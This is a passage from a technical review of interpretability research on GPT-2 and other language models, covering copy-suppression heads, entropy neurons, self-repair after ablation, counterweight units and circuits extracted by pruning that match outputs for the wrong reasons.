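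Totals over tens of thousands of units also can't rule out that a few units oppose particular tokens. A whole attention head in GPT-2 Small accounts for 64 channels, or 0.14% of the units, and one such head pushes against predictions in a way that is well understood.

### A head that suppresses copying

Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small tend to predict "love" again. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a late attention head, L10H7, that corrects this. When the earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. In this example, that can make "war" the top prediction.

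The head's weights fit this description. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token's logit among the ten that fall most. For 96%, a vector that predicts a token gets a higher attention score with that token than with any other.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything else the head does. They let it respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own logits. The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the output probabilities over ordinary web text, relative to replacing the head's output with its average.

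Earlier researchers had met this head in indirect object identification, the task of continuing a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. There it seemed to work against the right answer. If that name is "John", other heads copy it into the prediction. L10H7 treats this as one more case of copying and pushes "John" down, though not far enough to change the answer. On this task the head only does harm, but over ordinary text it lowers the model's loss. An auditor who tested it only on such sentences would describe its effect correctly and misjudge its value. (If someone removes the heads that copy "John", L10H7 has less to suppress and its opposition fades.)

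### Why opposing the right answer can help

Even a unit that usually opposes the right answer can improve a model. Suppose a model gives a copied word a probability of 99% and its only rival 1%, but the copied word is right just 90% of the time. The loss, −ln(probability given to the right token), averages

0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.470

A unit that subtracts 2.4 from the copied word's logit brings its probability down to 90%, and the average loss becomes

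0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

The unit lowers the probability of the right answer nine times out of ten, yet it reduces the loss by almost a third, because the loss penalizes a confident mistake much more than a slightly less confident correct answer. With the unit, the model is also calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Its accuracy is unchanged because the copied word is still the most probable every time. Accuracy improves only if the opposition changes the top prediction in the right cases, as with "love" and "war".

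McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 reduces GPT-2 Small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. They don't know whether that is why the head forms. It may exist to correct naive copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a side effect. It could also compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, which favours repeating the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, since weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

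### Neurons that suppress groups of tokens

Some neurons also specialise in lowering logits. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined five medium-sized GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They found "prediction neurons", which raise the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years, and "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of such a group. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

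Newer designs also tend to have both types of neuron near the output. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports them mainly in the last layers of OLMo-7B. Some models run one block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that most of these models have such neurons in the final layers, which run only once.

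A neuron that suppresses year tokens fires far more often when the next token is a year. This makes sense because a year is most likely to come next where the model already assigns years a high probability, which may be too high. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the many neurons that promote or suppress years form an ensemble whose partly independent errors average out. The firing pattern fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because it doesn't show how the neurons' errors are correlated.

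### Neurons that lower confidence in every token

Entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence without opposing any particular token. Just before computing the logits, the model rescales its final vector to a standard length. An entropy neuron makes this vector longer by adding a large component in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. The rescaling then shrinks the whole vector, including the parts that do affect the logits, so the logits move closer together.

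For example, logits of 6, 4 and 2 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron makes the vector twice as long, the logits become 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, so this mechanism can improve calibration but not accuracy.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, confirmed the mechanism by replacing the activations of neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with their averages, once normally and once with the rescaling held fixed. Holding the rescaling fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed most of the effect in some cases. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely to about a dozen of the vector's 768 dimensions, which the output matrix maps nearly to zero. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models,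 including LLaMA2 7B.

One of these neurons is especially active when a passage repeats and GPT-2 Small predicts the next token with very high confidence. Capping the neuron's activation at its level in the first copy of the passage reduced the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented large losses on confident mistakes, as in the calculation above.

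Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change the model's confidence by shifting probability between common and rare tokens. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This moves the output closer to the tokens' overall frequencies, because on average the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

In direct logit attribution, a neuron that suppresses common tokens shows up as negative contributions to their logits, but an entropy neuron barely shows up because the method holds the rescaling fixed. Oskin's accounting also holds it fixed, so an entropy neuron would add almost nothing to either the support or the opposition, however much it changed the model's confidence.

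## Self-repair: what happens when a component is removed

The researchers who first noticed that L10H7 lowers the model's score for the correct name also found that when they removed the heads that supply that name, other heads began to supply it. Language models show this self-repair on many tasks, which makes it hard to judge from an ablation how much a unit matters. Researchers disagree about whether the rest of the network takes over the removed unit's function or only appears to.

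### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, for example when it continues "Mary and John came in, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference over all the sentences was 3.56.

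"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144 in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others steer attention away from that name. Three "name movers" in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. Two "negative name movers", L10H7 and L11H10, lower the remaining name's logit.

To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The average keeps the grammar and the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. In a later repetition of the experiment, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the model's three name movers changed the right name's lead by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had named backup name movers, largely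 made up for the loss.

The MLP layers gave a similar result. The model could still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all of those later layers were. Several layers may do the same work all along, or later layers may compensate when an earlier one is removed. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, so one has to measure what the remaining layers contribute before and after the removal.

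McDougall and colleagues found that, among the heads downstream of the name movers, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the compensation because they had less copying to suppress. The backup heads worked differently. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes them attend less to the correct name. Without that output, they attend to the name more and copy it. The prediction itself is mostly not what reduces their attention, since most backup heads hardly reacted when McDougall and colleagues removed the direction for the correct name's logit from these heads' inputs.

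### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and compared this with how much the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

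For most prompts and layers, removing a layer caused a smaller fall than the layer's direct contribution. The fall should have been at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. Except in the last layers, the fall and the direct contribution were only weakly related.

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit, an effect the researchers call erasure, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and when the researchers removed attention layer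 23 (of 32), almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure.

They also gave a simplified model of each response. Suppose an upstream unit normally contributes u to a logit:

| | Downstream unit, intact network | Downstream unit, upstream unit removed | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Takeover | 0 | u | u and u |

In both cases, removing the upstream unit leaves the total unchanged and raises the downstream unit's contribution by u. The downstream unit takes over work only in the second case, so a rise after an ablation does not by itself show that a network has a reserve.

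### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time while models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, read ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

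self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For each head, Rushing and Nanda looked mainly at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. In models of all sizes, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

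The first is the normalisation that rescales the final vector to a standard length. A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing it usually makes the vector shorter. The rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If r is the old length divided by the new one,

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head shortens the vector by about 2%, so that r = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The small change in length makes up for nearly two fifths of the loss because it rescales the whole logit, even though no other unit has responded.

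How often this happens depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing the output with values from other text shortened the vector on 91% of the selected tokens, compared with 99% for the head's average and 100% for zero. Setting another head's output to zero, in a position where only the normalisation could respond, sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

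Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's share at around 30% but warn against treating this as precise. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct contribution, capped the result between 0 and 100%, and averaged the results. This measures a share of the head's contribution, although they also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair. The two shares can differ a lot. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's contribution and normalisation alone restores 30%, normalisation is responsible for half of the self-repair.

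The second mechanism is erasure by individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest of 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of cases.

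Different neurons compensate most strongly on different tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Choosing the strongest neurons separately for each token also exaggerates their role. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons change by small amounts that mostly cancel, so the increases from the top few neurons can add up to more than the layer's total compensation.

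### When ablation understates a unit

Self-repair can reverse a ranking of units. Suppose unit A contributes 3 logits and unit B contributes 1. If other units make up for 90% of A's contribution and none of B's, removing A lowers the output by 0.3 logits and removing B lowers it by 1. An auditor relying on ablation would conclude that B matters more than three times as much as A.

Rushing and Nanda think this does limited harm in the search for circuits. Most heads matter very little and a few matter a great deal, so the important heads usually stay on the list even when their measured effect is greatly reduced. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, as are heads in tasks where the compensation is almost complete. The small drop in performance after removing the three name movers shows how misleading such a case can be.

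Whether 0.3 is too low a figure for A depends on how the compensation works. If a backup starts up when A is removed, A was supplying 3 logits, and the ablation understates its role in the intact network. If a later unit was already subtracting 2.7, A's net effect was 0.3. The ablation then gives the right net effect, and direct logit attribution overstates it by leaving out the later unit's response to A. An auditor therefore needs to know which case applies, and removing A once may not reveal it.

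### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has one explanation after all, a response that is already active before any component is removed. They tested this by varying the strength of a unit's signal in steps instead of deleting the unit.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact, and they used only pairs on which the model judged both statements correctly. In each model, one or two neurons formed a "core" that accounted for much of the verdict. They measured the verdict's margin as the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. Replacing the core's activations with those from the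 partner statement reduced this margin by 53% to 57%.

The dose, λ, says how much of the core's signal is left. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 5, doesn't favour either verdict. On the true statement,

activation = 5 + 3λ

so a dose of +1 leaves the neuron intact at 8, a dose of 0 removes the signal by setting the neuron to 5, and a dose of −1 inverts the signal by setting it to 2. In general, the activation is the midpoint plus λ times half the difference between the neuron's values on the statement and its partner.

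Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses on this scale, but not necessarily to 0. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −1.67 on the true statement, which reverses the signal more strongly than a full inversion. On the false statement it is a dose of +1.67, which exaggerates the signal, because zero is further from the midpoint than the neuron's normal value of 2.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose can be large for a pair with similar activations, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in the experiments. Drawing replacement values from such a balanced set gives a dose near +1 or −1 at random, so about half of these ablations remove almost nothing. Some of the noise in self-repair may therefore come from the measurement method.

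### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how units downstream of the core respond to the dose. Each unit is a direction in the weights, in most cases a single neuron. They set the core to a given dose and swapped the downstream unit's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the same dose. The unit's contribution, E, is how much the margin falls. It includes effects that pass through later units, which direct logit attribution leaves out. They found that

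E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit is a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes that signal.

A counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −1 contributes −1 in the intact network. When someone removes the core's signal, the dose falls to 0 and the unit's contribution rises from −1 to 0, although nothing was switched on and the unit followed the same formula throughout. If the core contributes 3λ, the margin falls from 3 − 1 = 2 to 0. The core's contribution has fallen by 3 but the margin by only 2, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 1.

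A counterweight can also look exactly like a backup if its own contribution happens to hide its opposition:

| Dose λ | Counterweight with own = 0 | Counterweight with own = 1 | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −½ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 (inverted) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A perfectly neutral ablation compares only the rows for +1 and 0, where the last two columns are identical. The columns differ at the intermediate dose of +½, where the counterweight has already changed but the backup hasn't.

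### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose their units from the weights alone, before running any intervention, looking for directions that strongly raise or lower the logits of words for truth or falsity. The core could influence 81 of these directions. Of those, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

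Lines fitted to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in the contributions at +½ and −½. Each unit needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off.

The effects varied widely in size. One neuron in Gemma that promotes the word "wrong" opposed the verdict in the intact model but supported it when the core was inverted, and it alone then restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, removing the most prominent counterweight's support at the same dose reduced the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%.

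The weights also give some indication of how strongly a unit will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's write direction with each unit's read directions. γ tended to be larger in magnitude when the match was closer, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't reveal the sign of γ, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicted the unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it may not be specific to the response.

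A straight line is a good approximation here, but two other methods had lower error. Interpolating linearly between the measured points on either side of each new dose gave about a quarter of the straight line's weighted squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The curvature is small and hardly changes the estimates of γ.

A more serious problem is that these tests average over hundreds of statements. A backup could switch on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement. If the switching points are spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average will be a straight line even though the backup never responds in proportion to the dose on any single statement. Ruling this out would require checking the shape of the response on individual statements.

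### The indirect-object heads again

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the indirect-object circuit, where other researchers had chosen the task and the heads. They used 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped, and varied the dose on two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Seven of the circuit's ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These were L10H7, five of the backup heads, and the third name mover.

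Two more backup heads barely responded. The last of the ten, L11H10, had a clearly curved response, which Ahmad and colleagues traced to L10H7. The two heads do the same job, so L11H10 has less to suppress when L10H7 has already acted. When the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight. Their explanation is plausible, since McDougall and colleagues had already found that L11H10 suppresses more when it doesn't receive L10H7's output. But Ahmad and colleagues added this control after seeing the curved response, in order to explain it.

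L10H7 has the largest slope in magnitude (γ = −0.89), seven times the size of the next largest. Together, the two negative heads account for 71% of the total of all ten slopes, ignoring sign, but they accounted for only 39% of the compensation in McDougall and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because that experiment removed all three name movers and counted only direct contributions. Still, one would expect this gap if the backup heads respond more than proportionally once the third name mover is also removed, which would make them more like true backups than the straight lines suggest.

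### One cause or several

The two accounts agree on erasure neurons. An erasure neuron that subtracts 0.7x whenever a head adds x is also a counterweight. Varying the dose explains why such a neuron seems to help after an ablation. It also lets researchers find counterweights anywhere in the network, whereas direct logit attribution works best near the end.

Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the rise in the contributions of three prominent neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling also can't turn a unit's opposition into support, which happened with many of their units. Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30% is compatible with these results because the two experiments change the network differently. Ahmad and colleagues gave the core a value from the opposite kind of statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector,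 whereas deleting a unit usually does. They accept that normalisation contributes to self-repair after deletion, so self-repair after ordinary ablations has at least two causes.

The law could hold for every head in the circuit and still cover several mechanisms, because the slope describes how a head's contribution changes, not how the head produces it. L10H7 and the backup heads all have negative slopes, but when the name movers stop contributing, L10H7 attends less to the right name and the backup heads attend more to it.

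A counterweight differs from other units in that it responds in proportion to the signal, even when the signal weakens only slightly. Showing that a unit's response was present before the ablation isn't enough to identify a counterweight. The weights don't change when someone removes a unit, so they already determine how every other unit will respond, including one that stays inactive until the loss of signal passes some threshold.

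It is also unclear how much of self-repair is due to counterweights. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the units that came to support the verdict restored only 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention destroyed. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation restored about 70% in the middle layers of Chinchilla. They removed whole layers and studied a different task, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, no experiment has yet shown that proportional responses account for most of the compensation in a large model.

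Apart from the indirect-object test, the evidence comes from one task, measured only at the position where the model outputs its verdict. The units were also preselected, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of how common each is in the whole network. On ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found so much variation, a sentence usually has no natural partner, and the dose is undefined without one.

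Ahmad and colleagues say they can't rule out true backup, meaning a unit that doesn't respond to small changes in the core and becomes active only after the core is lost. The strongest evidence for backup in the indirect-object circuit is inconclusive. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the name movers and the backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. It also reports that the correct name's lead falls sharply when the name movers are removed and the heads it identifies as backups are held at their normal outputs.

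Both results show that these heads matter, but a counterweight would produce the same results. With the counterweight that has own = 1 in the table and a core that contributes 3λ, the margin is 3. Removing the core lowers the margin by 2, removing the counterweight leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 3, which is more than the separate losses combined. Fixing the counterweight at its normal output of 0 also prevents it from rising to 1 when the core is removed. A better test would be to weaken all three name movers together in small steps, one sentence at a time, and check whether the backup heads respond from the start.

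### Why training would produce compensation

Self-repair seems like a waste of weights, because networks in use don't lose their attention heads. One early explanation was dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary, though it might strengthen the effect in other models. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without offering evidence, that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can cope with the damage.

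Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine a rough estimate already in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. In support of this, the backup heads copy names in some ordinary text even when nothing has been removed, and they start doing so in the indirect-object task if they receive the input that normally goes to the name movers. However, some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have replacements.

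Counterweights can produce self-repair even if the network was never damaged during training. A unit that opposes a strong signal can improve the intact model by making it less overconfident, as L10H7 does. The signal is stronger on some inputs than on others, and a unit that opposes it less when it is weak will also oppose it less when someone deletes the signal. The spiking network of Barrett and colleagues compensates for lost neurons for a similar reason, since the inhibition that keeps its sum accurate is always active. Normalisation is even simpler to explain, because it rescales whatever vector it receives.

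The byproduct explanation fits Ahmad and colleagues' finding that the counterweights were already present in the four models before instruction tuning. It doesn't explain a unit that is useless until something breaks, if such units exist. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training could help test the explanation. McDougall and colleagues propose using them to check whether negative heads appear at the same time as the copying they suppress.

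## Extracted circuits that give the right output for the wrong reasons

A circuit that reproduces a network's output with everything else removed can still be false, as a sum of five contributions shows:

4 + 3 + 3 + 6 − 6 = 10

Suppose the first three units do the task, and the last two are unrelated to it and cancel each other out. Keeping the first three and setting the others to zero gives 10, the same as the full network. But keeping only the +4 and the +6 also gives 10. This second circuit is wrong because it omits two units that do the task and includes one that doesn't. It still matches the network's output perfectly and is smaller than the true circuit, so a search for the smallest matching circuit will return it.

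A common second check is to remove the circuit from the full network and see whether the network fails. In a plain sum, this check adds no information, because if the +4 and the +6 give 10 by themselves, the other three units must add up to 0. The network therefore fails without the false circuit, which makes the circuit look necessary as well as sufficient.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

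Circuits in ordinary models tend to be large and tangled. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to get simpler circuits by training transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

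They then gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Gradient descent set the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Nodes that were off stayed at their average value over the training data. At any loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models of similar ability.

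The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

The best evidence for these circuits is that one of them correctly predicted a mistake by the full model, which a false circuit would be unlikely to do. That circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

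Gao and colleagues nevertheless say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It has two conditions:

1. If the explanation treats two values of a unit as meaning the same thing, swapping them must not affect performance. A neuron that supposedly signals only "double quotation mark" should work equally well with its value from any other text that has one.
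2. If the explanation treats a unit as irrelevant, the unit must be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary text.

The circuits met the first condition on only some tasks. The second condition was much harder to meet than mean ablation, which tries just one replacement value. Gao and colleagues argue that this matters little, because pushing a network into an unnatural state should hurt its performance much more often than it helps. That is reasonable for a circuit picked at random, but pruning searches for the circuits that perform best, so it will find the exceptions, where the unnatural state helps.

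### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, the size advantage was smaller, and one sparse model had no advantage.

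One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name was female. Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it, with a loss below 0.05 (a probability of roughly 95% for the target word). The real task took only about 10 nodes, but the search must still have largely created the larger circuit rather than discovered it. Each switch is a trainable parameter, and there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from, say, 10,000.

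Drori also found that pruning changed what one attention head did. In the full model, the head attended strongly from the last word to the name, but in the pruned model it attended equally to every word. It still worked because the search had kept only channels that are nearly inactive except on names, so averaging over all the words still preserved the name's gender. The circuit therefore left out how the full model finds the name.

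Other nodes played different roles in the extracted circuit than in the full model. One seemed to classify sentences as questions or statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish the two. Another seemed to indicate the gender of the first name, but in the full model its final activation did not depend on that name.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit can also get these right by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model chose correctly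 in 81% of such cases, so it can't have been using the same rule.

Normalisation makes it easier for an extracted circuit to give the right output for the wrong reasons. Pruning shortens the model's final vector, so normalisation scales up whatever is left, as it does in self-repair. A few units that each push weakly towards the right answer can then look sufficient. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values from the full model, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to same-gender names in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scaling is not a complete remedy.

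These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that setting them to their average values would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao replied that setting nodes to zero had generally produced larger circuits in their own experiments.

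### Restoring the units that the search left out

According to a comment under Drori's post, such circuits arise when a search removes units that all matter but whose effects cancel. In a very large network, a search can get almost any output from very few units this way. In the five-unit sum, the search removes 3, 3 and −6, which add up to zero.

The comment also proposes a remedy. If the omitted units really are irrelevant, it should be possible to restore any of them without changing the output. One can restore random subsets, or let an adversary, in practice a second optimisation, look for the subset that does the most damage. The table applies this to both circuits:

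| Restored to the false circuit (+4, +6) | Output | Restored to the true circuit (+4, +3, +3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Nothing | 10 |
| One 3 | 13 | +6 | 16 |
| Both 3s | 16 | −6 | 4 |
| −6 | 4 | +6 and −6 | 10 |
| One 3 and −6 | 7 | | |
| Both 3s and −6 | 10 | | |

Both the false circuit and the true one fail, because restoring the −6 alone brings either circuit's output down to 4. If a coin toss decides whether to restore each omitted unit, the true circuit looks worse, with an average squared error of 18 compared with 13.5 for the false one.

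This objection is correct if the +6 and the −6 count as separate units. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so it is wrong to call each of them irrelevant. Treating them as one part that contributes 0 answers the objection. The parts are then 4, 3, 3 and 0, and the true circuit gives 10 with or without the fourth part. The false circuit is no longer possible, because it would have to keep the +6 without the −6.

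A single input can't justify this merger, however, because the two 3s and the −6 also add up to zero, and merging those three would protect the false circuit instead. A second input can distinguish the two mergers. Suppose the units now contribute 2, 5, 1, 3 and −3, for a total of 8. The last two still cancel, so the true circuit gives 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. The other group now adds up to 5 + 1 − 3 = 3, so the false circuit gives 2 + 3 = 5.

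Gao and colleagues merged two nodes that seemed to do the same job. They warn that merging can hide superposition, so they checked that the nodes' activations were closely correlated across the training text. Replacing one node with a rescaled copy of the other raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004.

### Parts that survive an adversary

Choosing the parts by hand is impractical in a language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, let training choose them. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices:

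W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads the input along one direction (v) and writes along another (u). For every token, an auxiliary network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. The part's strength may take any value from g to 1, so a part with an importance of 0 can be absent, present or anything in between. Training penalises both importance and any change in the model's output when the strengths are chosen randomly or adversarially. If two parts cancel each other but removing either one alone would change the output, both count as important.

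Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 active parts, of which 205 on average were important for any one token. They then searched for the parts that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". One search tested only the kept parts, and the other also tested them under random and adversarial restoration of the removed parts. The table shows the probability of "her", which is 0.586 in the full model.

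| Circuit | Kept parts alone | Random restoration | Adversarial restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts, ordinary search | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts, adversarial search | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts have a simple explanation, in which one path carries the princess's gender forward and another responds to the verb. They belong to the mechanism but are far from all of it, because other parts of the model promote different words and these six don't counteract them.

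Random restoration did not reveal this failure. A search that used random but not adversarial restoration found 14 parts, which also fell below 0.0005 against an adversary. Random restoration can miss the failure because the contributions of the omitted units mostly cancel, as errors do in an ensemble. Suppose a circuit omits 100 units, half contributing +1 and half −1. Restoring each unit with probability one half typically shifts the output by about 5, but an adversary can restore only the negative ones and shift it by 50.

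Another prompt provides some evidence that the problems the adversary exposes are not just artificial. After "<u,v", the full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention parts in the second layer reduces this to 0.015, so they clearly matter. When the extracted circuit runs alone, the probability stays near 1 even with the same parts removed. Under adversarial restoration, it falls to 0.021, in line with the full model.

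The decomposition is imperfect. With only the important parts in place, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. It also has limited resistance to adversaries: after 20 optimisation steps by the adversary, the KL divergence from the original output is 0.83. After 160 steps it is 25, compared with 67 for deleting every weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete resistance, because an unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Instead, they make the adversary choose one set of restorations for a whole batch of text.

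### Replacement models that skip a step

Ameisen and colleagues traced addition in a replacement model that uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP layers. Only a few of the transcoder's features are active at once, and each can write directly to the outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can bypass steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at ICML 2026, demonstrates this with a two-layer network built by hand to check whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer tests the two pairs, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced its outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but never used a feature in the second layer.

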